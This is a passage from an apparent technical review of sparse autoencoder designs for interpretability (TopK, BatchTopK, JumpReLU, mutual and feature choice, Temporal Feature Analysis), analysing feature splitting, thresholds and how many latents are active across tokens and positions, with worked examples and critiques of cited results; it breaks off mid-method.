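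The set of active latents can switch from token to token without any feature being split. If complex tokens share eight features that vary in strength and $k$ is 5, the five strongest features will differ between tokens, so the active latents will too, but the dictionary can still have exactly one latent per feature. Splitting becomes necessary when the SAE must also achieve a low error with too few active latents.

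Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a bound for this case. They consider a single feature that occupies a subspace of $d$ dimensions, and they fix its strength at $t$, so that its possible values lie on a sphere of radius $t$. They assume that these values fill at least a small patch of the sphere. If an SAE may use only $k < d$ latents at a time and must reconstruct every value to within an error $\varepsilon$, the number of latents $N$ that it needs for this one feature satisfies

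$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and the size of the patch. For a two-dimensional feature and one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. For a three-dimensional feature and one active latent, the exponent is 2, so halving the error quadruples it. Once $k$ reaches $d$, a latent along each axis of the subspace reconstructs the feature exactly, and splitting is no longer necessary.

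The number of latents an SAE needs to represent a feature whose values lie on a circle depends on how many latents can be active at once. If only one can be active, the SAE has to space latents around the circle, and the error is largest halfway between two neighboring latents. Keeping that error within 10% of the radius takes 32 latents, and keeping it within 5% takes 63. If two can be active, three latents spaced 120 degrees apart reconstruct every point exactly.

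The results on Gemma-2-2B are consistent with this. In the comparison by Stępień and colleagues, SAEBench's measure of splitting was 3.04 for TopK at $k = 20$, 2.15 at $k = 40$ and 1.23 at $k = 80$, against 2.89, 1.81 and 1.04 for BatchTopK. Doubling $k$ reduced splitting more than switching to BatchTopK did, so the average number of active latents appears to matter more here than whether the number can vary between tokens.

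Features can also split for reasons other than a shortage of slots. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the L1 penalty can favour extra latents even when a dictionary already has one for each axis of a feature. Suppose an activation of length 1 lies halfway between two perpendicular latents. Reconstructing it takes a value of about 0.71 on each, for a penalty of 1.41 (before the factor $\lambda$), but a third latent pointing along the activation would need only a value of 1. Training can therefore reduce the loss by adding latents between the axes. This result does not extend to TopK, which has no such penalty, but it means that SAEs whose number of active latents varies by token can split features too.

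*C²R* (2026) claims that TopK strictly favours both splitting and absorption. In absorption, a general latent stops firing wherever a more specific one also represents its feature. For instance, a comma might activate one latent for punctuation and another for commas. If the comma latent also includes the punctuation direction, the SAE can reconstruct the token equally well with one latent instead of two. On a complex token, the SAE can use the freed slot for a feature it would otherwise drop. On a simple token with slots to spare, freeing another slot has no benefit, so the claim holds only where slots are scarce. But both kinds of token use the same dictionary, so a latent that training has merged for the benefit of complex tokens will also fire on simple ones.

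### Why local dimension does not fix the count

Local dimension gives a lower bound, but no upper bound, on how many latents a token needs for exact reconstruction, although the argument for varying the count usually treats it as a measure of the number needed. A finite dictionary has finitely many supports of size $k$, and each can reach only a flat region of at most $k$ dimensions. Finitely many such regions cannot fill a patch of more than $k$ dimensions, just as finitely many lines cannot fill a sheet. Exact reconstruction throughout the patch therefore requires $k$ to be at least the local dimension. If some error is acceptable, fewer latents may be enough, as the calculation for Gaussian clusters showed.

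A token's local dimension can be smaller than the number of latents it needs because some features have constant strength. Suppose that the simple tokens in the worked example also have 8 active features, but that 6 of these are always present in their region with a strength of exactly 1 and only 2 vary. The complex tokens have 8 features that all vary. The local dimensions are 2 and 8, yet both kinds of token need 8 latents, and $k = 8$ suits them equally well. An SAE that set the count by local dimension would give the simple tokens 2 latents and drop 6 features, for a squared error of 6. A third latent pointing along the sum of the 6 constant features would remove this error, but it would combine six separate features into one activation.

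Curved features also raise the number of active latents above the local dimension, because a curve can span a subspace of two or more dimensions. For this reason, Dalili and Mahdavi define a feature's dimension by the subspace it spans. The months of the year form a ring in layer 8 of Mistral-7B. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 SAE latents for their response to month names, and the 12 that contributed most to the ring accounted for only 28% of the group's activation on those names.

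That figure counts latents over all months together. An SAE could use dozens of latents for a curve and still activate only one or two on any given token. Bhalla and colleagues measured how many latents are needed to reconstruct such curves in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, for concepts such as years, colours, temperatures and days of the week. They added latents one at a time, choosing the most useful first, and the variance explained kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the dimension of the subspace containing each curve. They averaged results over five types of SAE, including ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, in which the number of active latents can vary from token to token, so a fixed $k$ cannot be the only cause.

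A token that names a year may activate several latents, even though years lie along a single curve. Most of the SAEs had latents for the final digit, which fired every ten years, and other latents that carried information about the decade.

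## Sharing the budget across a batch: BatchTopK and threshold methods

BatchTopK (Bussmann et al.) changes one step of TopK so that simple and complex tokens can share a budget. It ranks scores across a whole batch of tokens instead of within each token.

### How BatchTopK selects latents

For a batch of $n$ tokens, one training step runs as follows:

1. The encoder computes a score for every latent on every token.
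2. The SAE ranks all the scores in the batch together and keeps the $n \times k$ largest.
3. It sets the rest to zero.
4. The decoder reconstructs each token from whichever latents remain, and training reduces the squared error, as it does for TopK.

Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096. With 16,384 latents and $k = 32$, the SAE keeps 131,072 scores out of about 67 million.

A batch of three tokens, with four latents and $k = 2$, has a budget of six:

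| Token | Scores | Kept under TopK | Kept under BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 5.0, 0.4 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.0, 2.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.0, 2.5 | 3.0, 2.5 |
| C | 2.8, 2.2, 1.9, 1.2 | 2.8, 2.2 | 2.8, 2.2, 1.9 |

If the latents' directions are at right angles, each dropped score adds its square to the error. The total error is 5.20 under TopK and 1.75 under BatchTopK. The difference comes entirely from moving one slot from token A, where it reduces the error by 0.16, to token C, where it reduces the error by 3.61.

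This rule is awkward to use after training. Token C would lose its third latent if its batch happened to contain more high scores, so a researcher's description of one sentence would depend on which other sentences the computer processed alongside it. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with a fixed threshold once training ends. They take the smallest score that survives in each batch and average it over many batches:

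$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{i,j}(X) \mid z_{i,j}(X) > 0\}\big],$$

where $z_{i,j}(X)$ is the value of latent $j$ on token $i$ of batch $X$. From then on, a latent is active on a token if its score exceeds $\theta$, whatever the other tokens are. The two-stage procedure is still in use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains with the exact ranking and then switches to a threshold estimated from training statistics, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the same switch.

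The threshold matches the ranking only on average. In the small example, the smallest surviving score is 1.9. If it is 2.3 in the next batch, the threshold becomes 2.1, and token C drops from three latents to two. The L0 of a trained BatchTopK SAE can therefore drift from $k$, particularly if the text or images it runs on differ from its training data.

A fixed threshold also removes a source of instability in TopK. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines latents that are active on a text but inactive on a paraphrase of it. Under TopK, a latent can become inactive even when its own score has not changed, because other latents on that token now outrank it. With a threshold, only the latent's own score matters, although a score barely above the cutoff can still fall below it on the paraphrase.

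### JumpReLU and its penalty on the count

The function that BatchTopK switches to after training comes from an earlier design, the JumpReLU SAE of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*. It is

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z - \theta),$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. A score of 2.0 with a threshold of 1.5 comes out as 2.0. An ordinary ReLU that used its offset to reach the same cutoff would output 0.5, because it subtracts the cutoff from every score that passes. JumpReLU separates the decision about whether a latent is active from the decision about how strongly.

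In a JumpReLU SAE, every latent has its own threshold, and training sets it. The loss charges a fixed price for each active latent:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0.$$

Because this penalty ignores the size of active values, it does not shrink them as the L1 penalty does.

L0 is a count that changes only when a score crosses its threshold, so a tiny change to $\theta$ almost always leaves it the same, and gradient descent has no useful slope for adjusting $\theta$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use straight-through estimators, which leave the SAE's output unchanged but substitute an artificial slope when computing training updates. This slope is non-zero only for scores in a narrow window around the threshold. Averaged over many tokens, the share of scores in that window can be used to estimate how fast L0 would change if the threshold moved. Bussmann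 and colleagues set the window's width parameter to 0.001 when they trained JumpReLU SAEs for comparison.

The designer of a JumpReLU SAE chooses the penalty $\lambda$ and learns the L0 only after training. To compare with BatchTopK at $k$ of 16, 32 and 64 on Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues had to find three penalties (0.02, 0.005 and 0.001) that gave roughly those counts. They regard this tuning as JumpReLU's main drawback, and note that it had led earlier work to compare SAEs with quite different L0 values.

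Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that BatchTopK's threshold was much higher than JumpReLU's and fell as L0 rose, since a lower threshold lets more scores pass. JumpReLU's thresholds rose with L0, which is less intuitive. They suspect the increase compensates for the encoder biases $b_{\text{enc}}$, which also rose, so the raw thresholds of two SAEs are not directly comparable. JumpReLU's thresholds also varied more between latents at higher L0.

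### Tokens, latents and a common pool

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats all these rules as solutions to the same allocation problem. The scores for a batch form a grid with one row per token and one column per latent. The SAE may keep at most $M$ cells, and the problem is to choose the cells that give the lowest reconstruction error.

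Finding the best set is hard because how much a latent helps depends on which others are active. Ayonrinde therefore assumes that the largest scores matter most, which he calls the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. He justifies this informally by noting that decoder columns have length one, so a latent with value $\varepsilon$ adds a vector of length $\varepsilon$ to the reconstruction. Switching it off changes the squared error by at most $2\varepsilon\lVert e\rVert + \varepsilon^2$, where $e$ is the current error vector. Removing a small value therefore changes the error only slightly, though it may still affect what the language model does next.

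Ayonrinde's term for TopK is token choice, since it keeps the $k$ highest latent values for each token. Mutual choice keeps the $M$ highest values across the whole batch. This is the same rule as BatchTopK, which he describes as concurrent work. Feature choice keeps, for each latent, the tokens on which it scores highest, so the number of active latents per token also varies.

Feature choice addresses the problem of dead latents. A latent that never reaches the top scores gets no updates from the reconstruction loss and can stay inactive permanently. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs counter this with an auxiliary loss, which trains the highest-scoring dead latents (usually 512 of them) to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. Feature choice instead guarantees every latent some tokens, which prevents any from dying.

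Ayonrinde found that guaranteeing every latent the same number of tokens performed worse, by more than 10% of loss recovered. Latents differ widely in how often they fire. In OpenAI's published SAEs, a latent's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank (a Zipf curve). Ayonrinde therefore sets the number of tokens for the latent of rank $i$ in proportion to $1/(i + \beta)$, with $\beta$ about 6.8 for GPT-2 Small. His training procedure starts with mutual choice and can finish with a period of feature choice.

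On layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, both rules recovered more of the model's loss than TopK at the same L0. Ayonrinde also reports no dead latents for SAEs with 16 and 34 million latents, which would require a very large batch. Activating each of 16 million latents on one token in his standard batch of 1,536 tokens would mean more than 10,000 active latents per token. At 100 per token, the batch would need 160,000 tokens.

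| Rule | What the designer fixes | Where the cutoff applies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK (token choice) | $k$ latents for each token | A separate cutoff for each token |
| BatchTopK (mutual choice) | $n \times k$ latents for the batch | One cutoff for all tokens and latents |
| Feature choice | A number of tokens for each latent | A separate cutoff for each latent |
| JumpReLU | A price $\lambda$ per active latent | A learned cutoff for each latent |

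### One multiplier per token, or one for all

The appendix to *Priors in Time* contains a derivation that makes the relationship between TopK and BatchTopK precise. Lubana and colleagues write each SAE as a constrained problem. For TopK, the constraint is that every token has exactly $k$ active latents. For BatchTopK, it is that the average over the $T$ tokens is $k$:

$$\text{TopK: } \lVert z_i \rVert_0 = k \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{BatchTopK: } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert z_i \rVert_0 = k.$$

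A Lagrange multiplier turns a constraint into a price in the objective. TopK has $T$ constraints and needs $T$ multipliers, while BatchTopK has one of each:

$$\text{TopK: } \sum_i \Big( \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 + \lambda_i \big(\lVert z_i \rVert_0 - k\big) \Big), \qquad \text{BatchTopK: } \sum_i \Big( \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \big(\lVert z_i \rVert_0 - k\big) \Big).$$

Each multiplier is the penalty for activating one latent. If the latents' directions are again at right angles, keeping a score $a$ lowers the squared error by $a^2$. The best choice is then to keep every score whose square exceeds the multiplier, so the cutoff is $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ for token $i$ under TopK and $\sqrt{\lambda}$ for all tokens under BatchTopK.

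In the three-token example, TopK must set the threshold on error reduction between 0.04 and 0.16 for token A and between 3.61 and 4.84 for token C to keep two latents on each. The threshold is therefore more than 20 times lower for token A than for token C, and moving a slot from A to C would reduce the reconstruction error. Under BatchTopK, any single threshold between 1.44 and 3.61 gives the right total number of latents.

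JumpReLU's objective has the same form, but the designer sets $\lambda$ instead of L0, and L0 adjusts during training. If the latents' directions were orthogonal and their scores accurate, JumpReLU and BatchTopK would choose the same latents. Trained SAEs don't meet these conditions, because thousands of directions share a space with fewer dimensions and interfere with one another. A latent whose score often includes interference does better with a higher threshold than one whose score is reliable, and of the two methods, only JumpReLU can give each latent its own threshold.

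In their appendix, Lubana and colleagues write BatchTopK's implied prior with $\lambda$ multiplying the absolute difference between $k$ and the number of latents a token uses. This would penalise a token for using fewer than $k$ latents, but BatchTopK has no such penalty, and the constraint they start from contains no absolute value.

They also conclude that all these SAEs assume the same distribution of counts at every position in a text. BatchTopK does count each active latent equally against the budget at every position, but the distribution of counts can still differ by position. If more scores pass the cutoff late in a passage, tokens there get more latents without any change to the objective.

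### Reconstruction at equal L0

Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on the residual streams of GPT-2 Small (layer 8) and Gemma-2-2B (layer 12), training each SAE on a billion tokens of web text. On both models, at an L0 of 32, it had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and raised the language model's loss by less. On GPT-2 Small it largely kept this advantage as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 24,576 latents.

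On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU on both measures at every sparsity level. On Gemma-2-2B, it reconstructed activations more accurately at all three values of $k$, but JumpReLU raised the model's loss less at $k = 32$ and $64$. An SAE can evidently reduce squared error on parts of the activation that the rest of the model hardly uses. JumpReLU was already a strong baseline, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues had reported that it reconstructed activations of the larger Gemma-2-9B better than TopK at the same sparsity.

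In May 2026, Stępień and colleagues published detailed tables that show roughly how large the advantage over TopK is. They used these results as baselines for an SAE that predicts the number of active latents. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in a shared space. The CLIP vectors have 512 entries, and the dictionary had 4,096 latents.

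| Activations | $k$ | TopK FVE | BatchTopK FVE | BatchTopK L0 | TopK FVE at that L0 (interpolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 0.828 | 0.831 | 19.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 38.3 | 0.855 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 75.6 | 0.880 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 160 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 150.6 | 0.902 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 320 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 302.3 | 0.925 |
| CLIP | 60 | 0.863 | 0.867 | 61.9 | 0.866 |
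| CLIP | 100 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 108.3 | 0.911 |
| CLIP | 140 | 0.933 | 0.943 | 152.8 | 0.941 |
| CLIP | 180 | 0.955 | 0.963 | 195.7 | 0.961 |
| CLIP | 220 | 0.970 | 0.977 | 235.2 | 0.974 |
| CLIP | 260 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 274.3 | – |

The reported scores don't compare BatchTopK with TopK at equal sparsity, because BatchTopK's thresholds let through too few latents on Gemma-2-2B and too many on CLIP. On Gemma-2-2B, at $k$ of 40, 80 and 160, BatchTopK matched TopK's FVE with about 5% fewer latents. On CLIP it did clearly better than TopK but used up to 9% more latents than its budget, including 108 for a $k$ of 100. Stępień and colleagues trained the CLIP SAEs on one image collection and evaluated them on another, which may be why the threshold let too many latents through.

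We can estimate TopK's FVE at BatchTopK's L0 by interpolating between TopK's results. At this matched L0, BatchTopK's FVE is consistently higher on both kinds of activation, but only by 0.001 to 0.003, so most of its apparent gain on CLIP came from its extra active latents. The tables don't report the spread across training runs.

Letting the number of active latents vary by token did not reliably improve the latents. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEBench's measure of absorption was higher for BatchTopK than for TopK at $k = 20$ (0.317 against 0.255), lower at 80 (0.116 against 0.159) and higher again at 320 (0.072 against 0.048). On targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing a few latents disrupts one concept without disturbing others, the two methods scored within 0.003 at $k$ of 20, 40 and 80, but at 320 TopK scored 0.174 and BatchTopK 0.062.

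### Whether a threshold follows dimension or magnitude

Stępień and colleagues accept that the number of active latents varies under a global threshold, but call the variation "largely incidental". Several high scores on one token may reflect redundancy or noise rather than distinct concepts. The multiplier derivation suggests a more precise objection. It justifies BatchTopK's allocation in terms of squared error, which depends on how strong features are as well as how many there are.

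Suppose a batch has two tokens and $k = 4$, so eight slots are available. Suppose also that the features point in orthogonal directions and each has its own latent. One token has 8 features of strength 3, and the other has 2 features of strength 1. BatchTopK gives all eight slots to the first token, so it reconstructs the second as only the SAE's constant offset. TopK would have reconstructed the second token exactly, using two latents, but dropped half of the first token's features.

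BatchTopK's total squared error here is 2, against 36 for TopK, so it does better on the loss it is trained to minimize. Its allocation roughly matches local dimension, which is higher for the first token if all the strengths vary, but the counts in this example follow feature strength. If the second token had 8 features instead of 2, all of strength 1, BatchTopK would still give eight latents to the first token and none to the second, although their local dimensions would be equal.

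Scaling each activation to length one before training gives long and short activations equal weight, which changes which features are kept. The complex token has length $\sqrt{72}$, about 8.5, so its features shrink from 3 to 0.35. The simple token has length $\sqrt{2}$, so its features shrink from 1 to 0.71. The simple token's two features now rank highest and are both kept. The remaining six slots go to the complex token, which loses a quarter of its squared length. In the original units, the total squared error rises from 2 to 18.

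Ayonrinde scales activations in this way. Lubana and colleagues instead divide all activations by a common constant so that their expected length is one, which leaves the ranking of scores unchanged. Two BatchTopK SAEs with the same $k$ can therefore distribute their active latents across tokens quite differently, depending on a preprocessing step that papers often mention only in an appendix.

Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, describe a related effect between latents, the "activation lottery", in which a rare but very strong feature can push more common, weaker features out of the batch's budget. Their Sampled-SAE scores every latent over the batch, keeps a pool of the highest-scoring ones, and runs BatchTopK within that pool. On layer 6 of Pythia-160M, pools of three to five times $k$ latents gave better probing accuracy and less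 absorption than plain BatchTopK, but plain BatchTopK had the lowest reconstruction error. Probing trains a simple classifier on a few latents to detect a known concept.

These results are weak evidence for the lottery itself. Oozeer and colleagues built a synthetic dataset with rare strong features to test it directly, but BatchTopK reached an FVE of about 0.99 on it, and the Sampled-SAEs trained so poorly that they postponed the planned comparison of recovered features. In explaining their scoring rules, they also wrongly state that the L2 norm ranks a latent with value 10 on half the tokens above one with value 100 on 5% of them. Over 100 tokens, the sums of squares are 5,000 and 50,000, so the rare, strong latent ranks higher. Their squared-L2 rule gives the same ranking, so neither of these two rules, which worked best, filters out rare spikes in the way they describe.

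Normalization does not help with signals that are spread thinly over many directions. Suppose part of an activation has length 10 and is spread evenly over 100 directions, so a typical coordinate is $10/\sqrt{100} = 1$. If the coordinates are Gaussian and the dictionary has a latent for each direction and sign, a threshold of 3 lets through 0.27 latents on average and keeps about 3% of the squared length. A different activation with a single feature of strength 4 gets one latent at the same threshold. The first has local dimension 100 and the second has local dimension 1, yet the first gets fewer latents on average. Scaling both activations to length one makes the contrast greater, because a typical coordinate of the first becomes 0.1 and the single feature of the second becomes 1.

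A fixed $k$ loses less in this case. With $k = 4$, TopK would keep the four largest of the 100 coordinates, however small, and these would account for about a quarter of the squared length.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove general versions of this. They model an activation from a passage of reasoning as a stable cue along one direction, such as the word "wait", plus Gaussian variation over $D$ other directions, which stands for the many ways of phrasing the same argument. They assume a perfect dictionary, so that any loss comes from the sparsity rule alone. Under an L1 penalty, the share of the spread-out part that survives is at most

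$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},$$

where $u$ is the cutoff divided by the typical size of a coordinate. For $u = 3$ this is 0.3%. A hard threshold keeps more, the 3% in the example, because the L1 penalty also shrinks the few values that pass. For a fixed total strength, $u$ grows with the square root of $D$, so the surviving share falls exponentially as the number of directions rises. Under TopK, the surviving share is at most $\frac{K}{D}\big(2\ln(2D) + 2\big)$, with $K$ the number of latents kept. This also goes to zero as $D$ grows, but far more slowly. The cue survives under both rules as long as it is strong enough.

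Ma and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the theory but do not test it. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected latents that responded more to reasoning than to other text. Between 45% and 90% of these also became active when they inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. Choosing latents by comparing two kinds of text would favour latents that detect particular words in any case, so the result does not isolate the effect of the cutoff.

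With a fixed threshold, the number of active latents rises with local dimension if each feature keeps its strength as the number of features grows, because the activation gets longer and more scores pass the threshold. If the activation's length stays fixed instead, as when every activation is scaled to length one, each of $s$ equal features has a strength proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, and past a certain number they all fall below the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.2, an activation of length one with more than 25 equal features would lose all of them.

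On the synthetic clusters of Hindupur and colleagues, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents as the dimension rose, which is evidence against the pessimistic case. The clusters had similar total variance, so each direction of the 126-dimensional cluster was about 4.6 times weaker than each direction of the six-dimensional one. Both designs have a separate cutoff for each latent, so the latents for the 126-dimensional cluster could have low cutoffs.

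After training, BatchTopK applies a single threshold $\theta$ to all latents. If the decoder columns have length one, every active latent contributes a vector of length at least $\theta$, so a weaker feature can appear in the reconstruction only as part of another latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU performs better at high L0 because its thresholds can settle near the right cutoff for each latent, whereas BatchTopK's single threshold can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

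## How many latents are active at different tokens, positions and contexts

A single threshold allows the number of active latents to differ between tokens, but it does not determine how much the number differs or on which tokens. The most direct evidence comes from two histograms of active latents per token, one by Bussmann and colleagues and one by Ayonrinde, both for SAEs that share a budget of active latents across a batch.

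### Two histograms

In the histogram by Bussmann and colleagues, some tokens activate a single latent and others more than 80. They conclude that activations contain varying numbers of latents and that TopK's fixed count is too restrictive. Whether 80 is unusually high depends on $k$, which was 16, 32 or 64 in their experiments, but the caption gives neither $k$ nor the model. If latents fired independently, the counts would have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{k}$. At $k = 64$ that is at most 8, so a count of 80 could be as little as two standard deviations above the average. At $k = 32$ it is at most 5.7, so 80 would be more than eight standard deviations above, which could happen only if many latents tended to fire on the same tokens.

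Ayonrinde's histogram, for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, has two peaks. Most tokens lie near the higher one, and tokens that are hard to reconstruct have somewhat more active latents than easy ones. He does not test what makes a token hard. He also scales every activation to length one, which limits the upper end of the histogram. If the latents' directions are roughly at right angles, each active latent accounts for at least $\theta^2$ of the squared length, where $\theta$ is the threshold, so no token can have many more than $1/\theta^2$ active latents.

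Neither paper breaks the counts down by position, type of token, subject matter or layer. They single out only the token that causes the low peak in both histograms.

### The beginning-of-sequence token

Many language models place a special token at the start of every text. If a model's activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens, its activation at this first token is always the same. That activation is an isolated point with local dimension zero. An SAE could reconstruct it exactly with one latent whose direction runs from the SAE's constant offset to that point.

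A TopK SAE still uses $k$ latents on it. Ayonrinde's mutual-choice SAE, which follows the same rule as BatchTopK, used about 10, and he points out that an ideal SAE would need only one. He suggests testing methods that let the count vary more on this token.

The other nine may be a result of how training works. Merging the ten latents into one would free nine slots for other tokens, but the benefit would appear only after the merge. Gradient descent adjusts the latents that are already active to reduce the current error, and the ten latents together reconstruct the marker with little error. Sharing a budget therefore lowers the count on an easy token, but not necessarily to the number it needs.

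Activating fewer latents on the start-of-sequence marker avoids waste but helps other tokens very little. Bussmann and colleagues used sequences of up to 128 tokens. If every sequence starts with the marker and $k$ is 32, reducing the marker's active latents from 32 to 1 frees 31 for the other 127 tokens. That is about a quarter of a latent each, or 0.8% of $k$. In the comparison by Stępień and colleagues, BatchTopK matched TopK's reconstruction on Gemma-2-2B with about 5% fewer latents, so most of the saving probably comes from ordinary tokens.

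### Latents that fire on many tokens

The average number of active latents equals the sum of the latents' firing rates:

$$L_0 = \sum_i p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active. A latent that fires on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to L0, as much as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. A few very frequent latents can therefore make up a good part of every token's count.

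In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens, in the JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind released for Gemma-2-2B. At layer 25, the last layer, they found 21 dense latents that raise or lower the probability of next tokens with a particular first letter. These made up 20% of the layer's dense latents, which implies a total of about 105. Since each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, together they account for at least ten active latents per token on average.

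Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are an artifact of training by removing the subspace that these latents span from the layer-25 activations and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. Dense latents therefore seem to reflect something present in the activations at most tokens.

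Many of the frequently active latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's value cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies both above and below the offset. On most tokens, one or the other is active, so the pair adds one to the count, whereas a single latent that fires on half of all tokens makes counts differ between tokens. Most latents that fire on over 30% of tokens have such a partner, which suggests that they raise the count by a nearly constant amount. Such a pair also fits the simplest link between local dimension and the number of latents, because it represents one direction of variation with one active latent.

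Some dense latents track the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. Sun and colleagues found them by correlating the activation's component along each latent's direction with these distances, over 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. Latents that track distance within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, and latents that track position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. Other dense latents respond to the type of word. In early layers, many fire mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, or mainly on other tokens. Position and word type therefore affect which latents are active, but the number stays the same if one latent of a pair switches off as the other switches on.

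The share of dense latents also varied by layer. It rose briefly in the first few layers, was stable from layer 5 to layer 23, and increased in the last two. These shares are based on firing rates averaged over all tokens, so they do not measure how much the number of active latents varies between tokens at any layer. Total L0 could also stay level as the dense share rises if other latents fire less. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparser features.

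### Adding words before a noun

Context can also remove latents. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether a more detailed description adds latents to those that are already active. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so they expected the token "shovel" to keep its latents and gain some for "yellow". They built 200 series of short prompts, each starting with a plain noun and adding up to five adjectives in front of it, and compared the latents active on the noun itself. Their measure is the lost-latent rate,

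$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|},$$

where $S_0$ is the set of latents active on the plain noun and $S_k$ is the set after $k$ adjectives. (Here $k$ counts adjectives.) If the noun starts with 40 active latents, loses 10 and gains 12, the rate is 25% although the count has risen to 42. The rate therefore measures how much the support changes, and the count can move in either direction.

A TopK SAE that always activates 40 latents can add five for "yellow" only by dropping five others. Bolik and colleagues note this and say that the behaviour they were looking for is unattainable with a fixed count. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs do not have this limit.

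Latents can still be lost when the number of active latents varies. Bolik and colleagues describe SAEs in terms of ReLU and JumpReLU, and they sort the lost latents by their scores before the activation function. A score near zero means the latent's direction has little to do with the new activation, while a strongly negative score suggests that something in the model is pushing against it. Latents do not compete for slots in either case. They report a substantial mismatch between how much a description changes to a human reader and how much the set of active latents changes. In their synthetic tests, however, sufficiently wide SAEs did combine features by adding latents, so the failure is not inherent in the SAE design.

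Some of the lost latents may have correctly become inactive. The prompts have the form "This is a shovel", and a latent for nouns that directly follow an article should become inactive when an adjective is inserted between them. A high rate of lost latents would then reflect a real change in the activation, which the language model computes from the whole phrase.

### Whether SAEs assume the same counts at every position

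The claim by Lubana and colleagues that standard SAEs assume the same distribution of counts at every position rests on treating the training objective as a statement about probabilities:

1. An SAE minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity term, and both are sums over tokens.
2. Minimising this total is equivalent to finding the most probable latent values, if the error term represents how well the latents explain the activations and the sparsity term represents a prior, the probability of those values before anyone has seen the data.
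3. Because the sparsity term is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product over tokens, with the same factor for each.
4. The number of active latents depends only on the latent values, so the prior treats it as independent at each position and identically distributed:

$$P(n_1, \dots, n_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(n_t),$$

where $n_t$ is the number of active latents at position $t$ and $P$ is the same function throughout. Lubana and colleagues set this against their finding that the dimension of activations grows with position. They infer that an SAE will fail to capture structure once activations become denser than its budget allows.

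For TopK the assumption is a hard constraint, as every position gets exactly $k$ active latents. For the other designs it is only a prior, and the count can still vary with the data. For example, a JumpReLU SAE with orthogonal latents and a penalty of 1.5 per active latent should keep every feature of strength 2, because keeping one reduces the squared error by 4. If an activation at position 5 contains ten such features and one at position 500 contains forty, the best counts are 10 and 40, even though the prior is the same at both positions.

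The number of active latents need not rise with position. If the later activation's norm is no larger than the earlier one's, its forty features have a strength of only 1 each, and representing any of them would add more to the sparsity penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error.

The beginning-of-sequence token, which always comes first, has far fewer active latents than most other tokens in both histograms. The number of active latents therefore varies with position under BatchTopK and mutual choice, at least between the first token and the rest. Bussmann and colleagues and Ayonrinde report nothing more specific about later positions. Lubana and colleagues measure the dimension of activations at each position but do not report the average number of active latents there for any standard SAE. Measuring it would require only a trained SAE and a set of passages, and would show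 directly whether the number of active latents grows as fast as the dimension.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

As a remedy, Lubana and colleagues propose separating what the earlier text already implies from what the current token adds, because earlier activations carry much of the same information as the current one. Projecting an activation onto the span of the previous 500 captured up to 80% of its variance. In Gemma-2-2B, 500 unrelated directions would capture only about 22% of a random vector's variance by chance.

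Temporal Feature Analysis writes the activation at position $t$ as the sum of a predictable part and a novel part, and both use the same dictionary $D$:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}.$$

The method works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current activation and all earlier ones in the passage into vectors of latent values.
2. An attention layer compares the current vector with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of the earlier ones. This gives $z_{p,t}$, the predictable part.
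3. The method subtracts $D z_{p,t}$ from the activation.
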